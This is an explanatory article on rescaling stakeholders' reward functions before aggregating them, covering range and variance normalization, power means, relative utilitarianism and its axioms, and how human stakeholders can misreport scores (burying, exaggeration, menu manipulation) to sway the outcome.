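# Normalizing stakeholders' reward scales before aggregation, and how each rule can be gamed

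## Why stakeholders' rewards need a common scale

Reward normalization means rescaling several people's preferences onto a common scale before combining them into one decision. It is needed wherever one choice has to serve many people, such as when a city sites a clinic, a charity divides a budget, or an AI system answers users who disagree about what a good answer looks like. Each person or group whose preferences the choice should serve is a stakeholder. The things to choose between, whether outcomes, answers or whole policies, are the options. A stakeholder's reward function assigns numbers to the options to represent that stakeholder's preferences. Economists and philosophers usually call it a utility function.

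*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) describes a typical case. Staff at a healthcare organisation train a policy that decides which beneficiaries to help next on a limited budget. One reward function might put older people first and another might put people on low incomes first, but the staff need a single policy. Adding the two functions together would be a little like adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one, because the numbers in a reward function come in arbitrary units. Somebody has to pick a common scale first. Range normalization sets each stakeholder's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, while variance normalization gives every stakeholder's numbers the same statistical spread. Both rules use the reward function that each stakeholder states or conveys (the stakeholder's report), which can be false.

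### What gambles reveal about one person

Any three numbers in the right order can record a stakeholder's ranking of three options, but the ranking alone does not determine how that person would choose under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry gives an example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Someone who assigns 5 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry with free hands should take the umbrella, because taking it is worth 5 on average and leaving it only 4. If the numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. A useful reward function therefore has to get the gaps between the numbers right, as well as their order.

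Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to measure the gaps between a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1, and both represent the same preferences.

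That holds in general. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions, some function u represents them, in the sense that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The conditions are:

- completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle;
- continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse prize is exactly as good as a middling one;
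- independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries does not change which of them the person prefers.

The function is unique only up to a change of the form u' = a·u + b, with a above 0. Here a is the unit and b moves the zero point. It is easy to see why neither can matter to one person's choices. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so every comparison between lotteries comes out as before. What survives the change is the position of a middle option between two others:

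(u(B) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Put a·u + b in place of u and the b's cancel in each difference, then the a's cancel in the ratio. (Real people sometimes violate independence, as Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s, and then no such function fits them exactly. That is a separate problem from the one here, which persists even for perfectly consistent people.)

Two travellers could share this whole pattern of preferences, including the 3/4, even if the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. They would accept and refuse the same lotteries, so their choices can't reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility compares this to school grades: Alice's 10 need not equal Bob's 10, just as an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving.

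### Ana and Ben

Two invented stakeholders, Ana and Ben, make the problem concrete. They must choose together among options A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw rewards | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Ben, raw rewards | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw sum | 100.6 | 71 | 0 |
| Ana, 0 to 1 scale | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben, 0 to 1 scale | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum on the 0 to 1 scale | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 |

Ana likes A best, Ben likes B best, and both put C last. If we add their raw rewards, A wins easily. If we first divide Ana's rewards by 100, which doesn't change her preferences, B wins narrowly. In the raw sum, A wins however Ben orders the three options, because his rewards span only one unit and Ana prefers A to B by 30.

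If option B is chosen over option A, Ana loses 30 and Ben gains 0.4 on the raw numbers, so her loss is 75 times his gain. On the 0 to 1 scale, she loses 0.3 and he gains 0.4, so her loss is 0.75 times his gain. Both calculations use correct reward functions for the same two people, so whether Ana loses more than Ben gains has no answer until someone fixes a common scale. Let Ana's full range from C to A count k times as much as Ben's full range from C to B. Option A then scores k + 0.6 and option B scores 0.7k + 1, so A wins when k is above 4/3. The raw numbers set k to 100 and the 0 to 1 scale sets it to 1, but neither value comes from Ana's or Ben's preferences.

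### Averages, products and the worst-off

Adding is only one way to combine rewards, and how much scale matters depends on the formula. The power mean covers a whole family of formulas with one parameter, p. For n stakeholders with rewards u_1 to u_n from an option, it is

M_p = ((1/n) × (u_1^p + … + u_n^p))^(1/p)

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses the power mean to compare voting rules, and Kim and colleagues use it to train policies. At p = 1 it is the plain average, which ranks options as the sum does. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the definition takes the limit. For p near 0, u^p is roughly 1 + p·log u for each reward u, and the mean of those terms raised to the power 1/p tends to the nth root of the product of the rewards, which is the geometric mean, also known as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum,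 the reward of the worst-off stakeholder. Lower p gives more weight to stakeholders with low rewards.

An option's power mean never rises as p falls. On the 0 to 1 scale, option A scores 0.80 at p = 1, 0.77 at p = 0 and 0.60 at the minimum, while option B scores 0.85, 0.84 and 0.70. B wins throughout here, but Kim and colleagues warn that in larger problems a small change in p can produce a dramatically different policy.

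In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin derives the power-mean family from a few requirements on a continuous ranking that treats everyone alike. Stakeholders who are indifferent between two options should not affect the choice between them. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number should not change the ranking. Moving reward from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged and the gap narrowed, should never count as a loss. Only power means with p at or below 1 meet all these requirements, with a tie-breaking version of the minimum at the far end, where p goes to minus infinity. When p is above 1, the formula favors inequality. At p = 2, for example, giving everything to one person scores higher than sharing it. Armstrong and Mattei extend the family to p = infinity, where only the happiest voter counts, and remark that this case largely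 represents unfairness.

Moulin's second requirement, which concerns multiplying *everyone's* rewards by the same number, assumes that the rewards already share a unit. Moulin acknowledges that this is believable only in some cases. How far someone lives from a proposed facility is an objective fact, and so, mostly, is how much of a vitamin someone needs, but nobody can measure a taste for cake or art on a common scale. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption without discussing it when they bound all stakeholders' rewards between the same two positive numbers.

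### Which arbitrary choice matters at which p

Give each stakeholder i a private unit a_i and a private shift b_i, and follow them through the formulas.

At p = 1, the total is the sum of a_i·u_i plus the sum of the b_i. The b_i add the same amount to every option, so the choice of scales can change the winner only through the relative sizes of the units a_i.

At p = 0, changing the units of each stakeholder i's rewards by a factor a_i multiplies every option's product by the same number, a_1 × … × a_n, so the winner stays the same. Only the choice of zero points matters, because adding a constant to a stakeholder's rewards does not factor out of the product and can change the winner.

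At p = minus infinity, the formula uses only the lowest stakeholder's reward, and rescaling or shifting one stakeholder's rewards can change which stakeholder is lowest.

The table illustrates these points with Ana and Ben. Each row starts from their 0 to 1 scores and makes one change that preserves both people's preferences. The figures are the scores of A and B, in that order.

| Change | Sum (p = 1) | Product (p = 0) | Minimum (p = −∞) |
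|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6, 1.7: B | 0.6, 0.7: B | 0.6, 0.7: B |
| Ana's rewards × 100 | 100.6, 71: A | 60, 70: B | 0.6, 1: B |
| Ben's rewards × 100 | 61, 100.7: B | 60, 70: B | 1, 0.7: A |
| Ben's rewards + 1 | 2.6, 2.7: B | 1.6, 1.4: A | 1, 0.7: A |

For values of p between these cases, both the units and the zero points affect the result. The minimum requires less than the table suggests, because it depends only on who is lower than whom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry explains, applying the same order-preserving transformation to everyone's rewards doesn't change how the minimum ranks the options.

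Multiplying stakeholders' rewards together seems to avoid the need for a common scale, and some researchers recommend it for that reason. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, observes that changes of scale affect comparisons based on the sum or the minimum but not those based on the product, and that normalizing removes this effect from the other two. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example from game theory. The price of anarchy is the best welfare a group could reach divided by the welfare it gets at its worst equilibrium, where each player acts selfishly. Tripling one player's payoffs changed no one's behaviour, but it moved the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 when welfare was the sum of payoffs. When welfare was the product, the price of anarchy stayed at 9/4.

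In return, the product needs a baseline, an outcome that counts as zero for everybody. Shilov and colleagues use the outcome in which no player gets any resource, which is natural when the problem is dividing a resource. Many disputes have no such outcome. If two people disagree about how a school should teach history, for example, it is hard to say what "getting nothing" would be. The choice of baseline can change the result, as the last row of the table shows: adding anything over 1/3 to Ben's rewards switches the product's choice from B to A. The formula also strictly requires positive rewards, and when p ≤ 0, a single stakeholder's reward of zero makes an option's score zero, however much everyone else likes it.

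Measuring each person's rewards more finely does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of ranking them can handle every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of options without considering the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with full reward functions does not help if rewards cannot be compared between people, as *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) recounts. A rule that avoids such comparisons must therefore relax one of Arrow's conditions. The product relaxes the pairwise condition a little, since every verdict also depends on the baseline. Normalization relaxes it more, since each stakeholder's scale depends on the whole menu of options. It would be too strong to conclude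 that collective choice is impossible without comparing people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) treats that old claim as conclusively refuted on a narrow reading, though it is much more favorable to a broader one.

### What a common scale is for

People can have different aims when they normalize. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly consider a person undecided between rival moral theories, but that problem has the same form as combining stakeholders' rewards, and they explain the aims using ordinary people as examples.

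One aim of a common scale is to state how strengths of preference really compare. Putting everyone on a 0 to 1 scale for this purpose makes the factual claim that Ana's best option is as good for her as Ben's best is for him, and that their worst options are equally bad for them. Whether any fact could make this claim true or false depends on what welfare is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice points out. If welfare is a private feeling, comparisons between people are hard to justify. If it is getting what one wants, there is some case for treating people as equally well off when they get everything they want, and also when they get nothing they want. But that view has difficulty with expensive tastes and with people who have learned to want little.

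A different aim is to give everyone a fair share of influence. The scale can then deliberately misrepresent how strong people's preferences are. Suppose one person really does have enormously stronger preferences than anyone else, which philosophers call being a utility monster. One might still think it unfair for that person to decide everything, and so scale down their reward function before adding it to the others.

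The last aim is a workable agreement among people whose preferences have no true common measure. Ana and Ben need only a procedure that both can accept, and nobody has to claim that Ana's 1 equals Ben's 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that range voting, in which voters score every candidate on a fixed scale, could be understood this way.

The aims can lead to different choices for Ana and Ben. If there is good evidence from outside their reward functions that Ana's stake is twice Ben's, then k is 2, which is above 4/3, and someone who wants the true comparison should choose A. Someone who wants equal influence may accept that evidence and still keep the 0 to 1 scale and choose B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side on which aim is correct, and they report disagreeing among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on the true comparison. For most practical systems,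 the fairness and agreement aims seem more defensible, because the outside evidence that a true comparison needs is rarely available.

### Two directions of lying

Suppose Ana knows how the decision works and wants A. If the rule adds up the raw reports, she can double hers to 2, 1.4 and 0, and A then beats B by 2.6 to 2.4. This is exaggeration, which means reporting larger differences between options than one feels. If the rule instead picks the option whose lowest report is highest, doubling doesn't help her, but halving does. Her reports of 0.5, 0.35 and 0 are then the lowest for both A and B, so A wins by 0.5 to 0.35. This is compression, which means reporting smaller differences, or lower satisfaction, than one feels. Whether exaggeration or compression helps her depends on p.

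It is odd to call either report a lie, because the numbers 2, 1.4 and 0 represent Ana's preferences over gambles exactly as well as 1, 0.7 and 0 do. Doubling is dishonest only if there is an agreed scale. Without one, she has merely chosen a different unit. Any rule that rescales each report before combining it removes the effect of that choice, since it turns both the doubled and the halved report back into 1, 0.7 and 0.

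Rescaling cannot undo a change in where B sits between Ana's worst option and her best. Suppose she reports 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C. Range normalization leaves these figures unchanged because her worst option is already at 0 and her best at 1, so A beats B by 1.6 to 1.5. A would also win if she reported any other figure for B below 0.6. This time the report is false on any scale, because it implies that Ana would swap B for an even chance of A or C, when in truth she would want a 70 per cent chance of A.

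## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

The 0 to 1 scale in the Ana and Ben tables is range normalization. It replaces each reward u(x) in a stakeholder's reward function with

(u(x) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest rewards that this stakeholder gives to any option. Subtracting the minimum settles the zero point, and dividing by the range settles the unit. Like the traveller's 0.75 for Bangkok, Ben's 0.6 for option A can be read off his choices between lotteries.

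Relative utilitarianism applies range normalization, then ranks options by the sum of the 0 to 1 scores. The name comes from Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), but the idea is older. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) traces it to Arrow's 1951 book, which credits Abraham Kaplan.

Normalized scores can be combined with any power mean, not only added. A bargaining rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, for instance, equalizes people's normalized scores instead of maximizing their sum. When p is 0 or below, though, any option that is somebody's worst gets a group score of 0. If Ana and Ben had only A and B to choose from, each option would be one person's worst, so both options would have a product and a minimum of 0. In a large group, every option may be somebody's worst. Rescaling to a range of 0.1 to 1 avoids these zeros, but the result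 then depends on the choice of 0.1.

The formula also fails for a stakeholder who is indifferent between all the options, because it divides by zero. Peitler and Schlag (2024, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*) give such a person a score of 0 for every option. This is harmless when scores are added, but when they are multiplied it makes every option's product 0, so in that case it is better to leave the person out.

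### The axioms behind the sum

Most arguments for relative utilitarianism build on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each stakeholder's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group's do too. Suppose also that the group prefers lottery A to lottery B whenever at least one stakeholder does and none prefers B (the Pareto condition). Then the group's reward function must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' reward functions, plus a constant. This supports the power mean with p = 1 in particular. Power means with lower p amount to adding up concave transforms of the scores, and Fleurbaey and Zuber note that such rules violate the Pareto condition once lotteries are involved.

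Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's function by 10 and dividing his weight by 10 leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so choosing weights and choosing scales are the same problem. Relative utilitarianism settles both by putting everyone on a 0 to 1 scale with a weight of 1, and several economists have looked for axioms that imply only this rule.

Dhillon and Mertens start from Arrow's conditions, including independence, which requires a rule to rank each pair of options without using information about the others. Ana's 0.7 for B depends on C, so a rule that obeys independence cannot use it. They therefore drop the part of the condition that stops strength of preference from mattering, and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the weakened axioms. They still require that redundant options not influence the ranking of the others. An option is redundant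 if some lottery over the other options is as good for every stakeholder. If Ana scores a new option E at 0.85 and Ben scores it at 0.8, both value it the same as a coin flip between A and B, so E should not affect how the group ranks the rest.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule with a simpler proof. They use a planner's choices for the group to infer the planner's exchange rate between any two people. If Ben's chance of getting his best option instead of his worst rises by one percentage point, the exchange rate is the number of points by which Ana's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst must fall to leave the planner indifferent. Under relative utilitarianism this rate is always one, which follows from three axioms and the Pareto condition.

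Separability requires the exchange rate between Ana and Ben to depend only on their own preferences. Suppose a third stakeholder, Cal, changes his mind, leaving Ben as the only one who dislikes A. A planner might want to raise Ben's weight to protect minorities, but separability forbids it. With three people, the rates from Ana to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ana must multiply to 1. If only Ana's preferences change, the Ben–Cal rate stays fixed, so any changes in the other two rates must cancel. The Ana–Ben rate cannot depend on Cal's preferences, and the Cal–Ana rate cannot depend on Ben's, so the size of the change must depend on Ana's preferences alone. Each person's weight can therefore depend only on that person's own preferences.

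The invariance axiom deals with redundant options. Suppose everyone except Ana is indifferent between A, B and C, while Ana ranks B between the other two and then lowers her score for B from 0.7 to 0.4. Before and after the change, B is equivalent for everybody to some lottery over A and C, so the group can offer its members the same combinations of scores. The axiom therefore requires Ana's exchange rates to stay the same. A chain of such single changes can turn any set of preferences into any other, so her weight cannot depend on her preferences. This rules out a paternalistic planner who gives less weight to people with bad taste.

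Anonymity requires the planner to treat everyone alike, so if Ana and Ben swapped preferences, they would swap exchange rates too. Once the weights no longer depend on preferences, anonymity makes the weights equal.

The proof needs at least three stakeholders, more than six times as many options as stakeholders, and no two stakeholders with identical preferences. A thousand users choosing between five answers would be far outside these limits. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description of how a planner might behave, without claiming that they are right, and leave open whether real planners behave this way.

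Invariance is the axiom to debate because it separates range normalization from its main rival, variance normalization. Variance normalization satisfies the other two axioms because it treats everyone alike and bases each person's weight only on that person's own rewards. But when Ana lowers her reward for B from 0.7 to 0.4, the variance of her rewards changes, and so does her weight. Someone who thinks middling options should affect a stakeholder's influence has no reason to accept invariance.

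Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a shorter argument for equal weights. They measure the strength of a preference between two lotteries by the difference in their 0 to 1 scores. Suppose replacing one lottery with another lowers Ana's score from 0.8 to 0.5, raises Ben's from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves everyone else indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent too, because Ana and Ben have opposed preferences of equal strength. By Harsanyi's theorem, Ana's weight times 0.3 must then equal Ben's weight times 0.3, so the weights are equal. The argument works even with two stakeholders and one set of preferences, provided each stakeholder has a preference between some pair of lotteries that leaves everyone else indifferent.

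The proof is short because the axiom already assumes the scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this. They ask why one should not measure one person's strength of preference by the square root of the difference and another's by its cube, and they call their own arguments against doing so contentious. They also follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle and cannot be shown scientifically. So the axiom clearly states what a supporter of the 0 to 1 scale believes, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the scale.

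### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the 0 to 1 scale follows from a particular theory of welfare, so it needs no appeal to fairness. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) gives a detailed summary of Hausman's article. A language model wrote the summary, and Hausman called it accurate.

The theory is that a person's welfare is the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. If two people, Ira and Jill, each have their worst possible outcome, neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. Ranking Jill's worst below Ira's would bring in some other idea of welfare, such as how bad she feels. The same goes for two people who both have everything they want. Hausman also argues that if Jill's preferences changed to match Ira's exactly while her welfare stayed the same, a theory that placed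 her worst outcome lower than his would imply that her welfare both had and had not changed.

Hausman did not mean this as a recommendation. He thought the comparisons the scale produces are morally unacceptable, and concluded that welfare cannot be preference satisfaction. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, reads him the same way. The argument also requires reward functions to have a top and a bottom, and many people's may not.

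Weintraub's 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects Hausman's arguments that no other comparison is available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also disagree with Hausman, since they propose several other ways of building a common scale from preferences alone. Hausman could reply that those scales equalize something other than satisfaction, but that reply works only for someone who already accepts the theory of welfare he was attacking.

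### Objections to equal extremes

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the 0 to 1 scale is only one of several equally symmetrical choices. Another is to set each person's worst option at 0 and make their scores add up to 1. Suppose there are ten options, and one stakeholder likes nine of them equally while another likes only one. Range normalization gives both of them a full point for each option they like. On Sen's alternative, the person who likes nine options can give each only 1/9 of a point, so the pickier person has nine times the influence on any single choice. Hausman answered that this alternative does not measure how far a preference is satisfied. But if the aim is fairness, Sen's objection still holds, because symmetry alone does not single out the 0 to 1 scale.

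Sen also doubted that people have the same capacity for satisfaction. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Fleurbaey and Zuber repeat, a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar, and the dollar counts as equally important to both on the normalized scale. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the scale isn't meant to measure how much people enjoy things. In their view, using it only requires society to treat everyone's best outcomes as equivalent, and everyone's worst outcomes as equivalent.

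Fleurbaey and Zuber's own objection is about people who differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose Ana and Ben must divide 100 units of money, and each cares only about their own share. Ana is neutral about risk, so her score is her share divided by 100. Ben is cautious, and his score is the square root of his share divided by 100. With 25 units, Ana scores 0.25 but Ben scores 0.5, because he values a certain 25 units as much as an even chance of all 100.

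| Rule applied to the 0 to 1 scores | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 75 | 25 |
| Product (p = 0) | 67 | 33 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 62 | 38 |

Ben does worse than Ana under every rule in the table. On this scale, he counts as better off than she is whenever they have equal shares short of the full amount, although Fleurbaey and Zuber think it more natural to see risk aversion as a burden. When the scores are added, the allocation depends on how fast each score rises. An extra unit raises Ben's score more than Ana's below 25 and less above it, and that crossing point depends on the shapes of the two curves. Fleurbaey and Zuber would instead give everyone's reward function the same level and slope at the poverty line, so that anyone below the line gains more from an extra unit than anyone above it.

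They also point out that economic problems often have no best outcome, because more money is always better. Both problems are serious for dividing income but seem less pressing when the options are a fixed list and there is no outside standard such as a poverty line, as when a school chooses a history curriculum.

### Which options set the extremes

So far, min and max have meant the extremes over "the options", without specifying which options. Narrow normalization takes them over the options currently available, and broad normalization takes them over every option that might ever arise.

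Peitler and Schlag illustrate the difference with a case from David Pearce. Five kindergarten children face a choice between x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Narrow normalization reflects only which of the two options each child prefers, so x wins by 4 points to 1. If the range also includes possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, losing one toy in 1,001 might lower a child's score by 0.001. Option x then scores 4 and y scores almost 5.

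For each version, Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem whose conditions resemble Arrow's, with one loosened. Preferences about unavailable options still don't affect the narrow version, but its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. The broad version's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, but preferences about unavailable options affect it.

Narrow normalization can lead a group round in a circle. Take three stakeholders whose scores over all three options are as follows.

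| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

If only A and B are available, narrow normalization gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0. Ana and Cal prefer A, so A wins by 2 to 1. Between B and C, Ana and Ben prefer B, so B wins by 2 to 1. Between C and A, Ben and Cal prefer C, so C wins by 2 to 1. The group chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so if it decides by a series of pairwise votes, their order determines the result. Broad normalization over the three options keeps the scores in the table for every pair, so B beats C, C beats A, and there is no cycle.

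Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind, not only range normalization, can produce a cycle, because with two options all such methods reduce to counting how many stakeholders prefer each option. They regard this as a reason to normalize broadly, though perhaps not a decisive one. They give more weight to the objection that narrow normalization treats every decision as equally important to everybody, so a choice of lunch menu matters as much to a stakeholder as a choice of surgery.

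The difficulty with broad normalization is that someone has to decide which outcomes might arise. If the list includes every conceivable outcome, the range runs from the worst torment to the greatest bliss a person could have, and the options in a real decision are close together somewhere in the middle. Hausman's version takes the extremes over everything a person has ever conceived of, and he concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss then come out worse off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest averaging the range over the menus a decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each menu seemed before any evidence came in. They admit that this would be much harder to use than the narrow version.

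Broad normalization is workable when the list of options has a natural limit. Peitler and Schlag apply it to a company that charges students and adults different prices. With different prices, students get $10,000 of consumer surplus (the value they receive beyond what they pay) and adults get $61,250. With a single price, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000, so the single price gives the larger dollar total. Each group does best when the price equals the production cost, which is zero here. Students would then get $40,000 and adults $245,000. Dividing by these maximums gives each group 0.25 under different prices, compared with about 0.06 for students and 0.33 for adults under the single price. If the groups are the same size, relative utilitarianism therefore favors different prices. Narrow normalization over just the two policies would produce a tie.

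### Changing the weights by adding an option

Under narrow normalization, whoever chooses the options on the menu can change how much weight each stakeholder gets. Suppose Ben's scores for A, B and C are multiplied by 10, to 6, 10 and 0, while Ana's stay at 1, 0.7 and 0. Ana then proposes a fourth option, D, which she rates at 0 and Ben rates at −10.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with or without D | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
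| Ben, without D | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Ben, with D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum without D | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | – |
| Sum with D | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ben's range has grown from 10 to 20, so every difference between his other normalized scores has halved. His preference for B over A was worth 0.4 and is now worth 0.2, while Ana's preference for A over B is still worth 0.3, so option A wins. Nobody would choose D, and neither Ana nor Ben has misreported anything.

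In general, adding an option multiplies a stakeholder's weight by the old range divided by the new one. An option that Ben rated at −90 would cut his weight to a tenth, and worse options could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Options he loves can also reduce his weight. If Ana instead proposed an option that Ben rates at 20 and she rates at 0, his range would also double, and A would win with 1.3 points against 1.2 for B and 1 for the new option. Ben could respond to D by proposing an option that Ana rates at −1 and he rates at 0, which would halve her weight and make B win again, by 1.85 to 1.8. A group that let its members add options freely could therefore expect many bad proposals.

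Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an option can reverse the group's ranking of two others. They call this arguably unsatisfactory and compare it to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points according to rank. An added option that falls within everybody's existing range cannot cause a reversal, because it leaves every minimum and maximum unchanged.

Deleting options that nobody would choose is a poor solution, because those options make it possible to measure how strongly people prefer the others. C is such an option too, since Ana and Ben both put it last. Without C, each would score their favourite at 1 and the other option at 0, so A and B would tie at one point each. The practical question is therefore who gets to choose the unwanted options. Fixing a broad list before anyone knows which decision is coming makes the manipulation harder, though the people who write the list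 would still have some power.

### Stakeholders who hardly care

Range normalization stretches every stakeholder's preferences to the full scale, even when those preferences are slight. Suppose a city must put a clinic at site P or site Q. Dee and Dev would each travel 10 minutes to P and 12 to Q. Eve would travel 90 minutes to P and 10 to Q. If the two sites are the only options and everyone wants a short journey, Dee and Dev each score P at 1 and Q at 0, and Eve does the reverse. P wins by 2 to 1, which saves Dee and Dev two minutes each and adds 80 minutes to Eve's journey. If the scale instead runs from 0 for a 100-minute journey to 1 for no journey, Q wins, because P gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and Q gets 0.88 + 0.88 + 0.9 = 2.66.

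The stretching also creates a sudden jump, since Dee would keep her full point if her journeys differed by one second but lose it if they were equal. This is a particular problem when the reward functions are estimates. For someone who barely cares, most of the measured difference between options may be noise, which the formula stretches to the full range.

Whether this is fair depends on what the common scale is for. If it is meant to measure how much each person stands to gain, the narrow result for the clinic is clearly wrong. Similarly, Grilo rejects the scale because it seems to make one bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as one human's. If the purpose is equal influence, the stretching is easier to defend. Ordinary elections give a voter with a faint preference the same vote as one with a lot at stake, and many people consider that fair. Even then, Cotton-Barratt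 and colleagues deny that equal ranges give equal influence, because the range ignores how the options between the extremes are spread out.

There is also a practical reason to accept some stretching. The clinic case looks unfair because we can compare everyone's stakes in minutes. Without a shared measure like that, we cannot tell from preferences over lotteries whether a stakeholder is nearly indifferent or cares enormously. If a rule asked people how much they cared and gave less weight to those who cared little, everyone would have a reason to claim to care a lot. Where a shared measure exists, as with travel time, using it directly seems better than normalizing.

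## Misreporting under range normalization when scores are added

Range normalization cancels any change of unit, but stakeholders can still misreport where the options between their worst and best fall on the scale. When the group adds the scores, doing so can get them a better outcome than honest reporting would.

### Ana's lie and Ben's answer

Ana scores A, B and C at 1, 0.7 and 0, while Ben scores them at 0.6, 1 and 0. If both report honestly, B wins by 1.7 to 1.6, but Ana can make A win by reporting any score below 0.6 for B. Reporting a falsely low score for an acceptable option to help a favourite is called burying.

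Now let n people share Ben's preferences, and let b be the score that Ana reports for B. A gets 1 + 0.6n and B gets b + n, so A wins only if b is below 1 − 0.4n. Against two such people, Ana must score B below 0.2. Against three, she would need a negative score, which the scale doesn't allow, so no lie works. Her honest report puts A ahead of B by 0.3. Scoring B at 0 raises that lead to 1, the most the scale allows, but three people like Ben put B ahead by 1.2.

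Ben can lie as well, by scoring A at 0.

| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.6 | 1.7 | B |
| Only Ana buries B | 1.6 | 1 | A |
| Only Ben buries A | 1 | 1.7 | B |
| Both bury | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Ana does better by scoring B falsely low, whatever Ben does. If Ana is honest, Ben loses nothing by scoring A falsely low, and if she isn't, doing so gets him a coin toss instead of a defeat. Both therefore have reason to misreport, and the group ends up deciding by coin toss.

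Lying matters more when whole factions do it. Suppose everyone in a large group shares either Ana's preferences or Ben's. With honest reports, each person on Ana's side adds 0.3 to A's lead and each person on Ben's side subtracts 0.4, so Ana's side must make up 57 per cent of the group for A to win. That threshold falls to 29 per cent if only Ana's side buries, rises to 77 per cent if only Ben's side does, and becomes a simple majority if both do.

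### The best report in a large group

Ana knew exactly what Ben would report, but in a large group, a stakeholder has at most a rough idea of which options might finish close together. Under approval voting, each voter marks as many options as they like, and the option with the most marks wins. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, analyses a voter's choice using the chance of a close race between each pair of options. The same method gives the best report under range scoring.

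Let q(x, y) be the pivotal chance for options x and y, meaning the probability that scoring x a full point above y changes the winner from y to x. Assume that a smaller gap changes the winner proportionally less often. Write u for the stakeholder's true rewards and r for the report. Compared with giving every option the same score, the report brings an expected gain of

sum over pairs {x, y} of q(x, y) × (r(x) − r(y)) × (u(x) − u(y))

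Collecting the terms that contain r(x) turns this into

sum over x of r(x) × c(x), where c(x) = sum over y of q(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y))

So each point given to x is worth c(x) to this stakeholder. The gain is linear in every score, and the stakeholder can set each score independently, so the best report gives 1 to every option with positive c(x) and 0 to every option with negative c(x). If c(x) is zero, any score does equally well.

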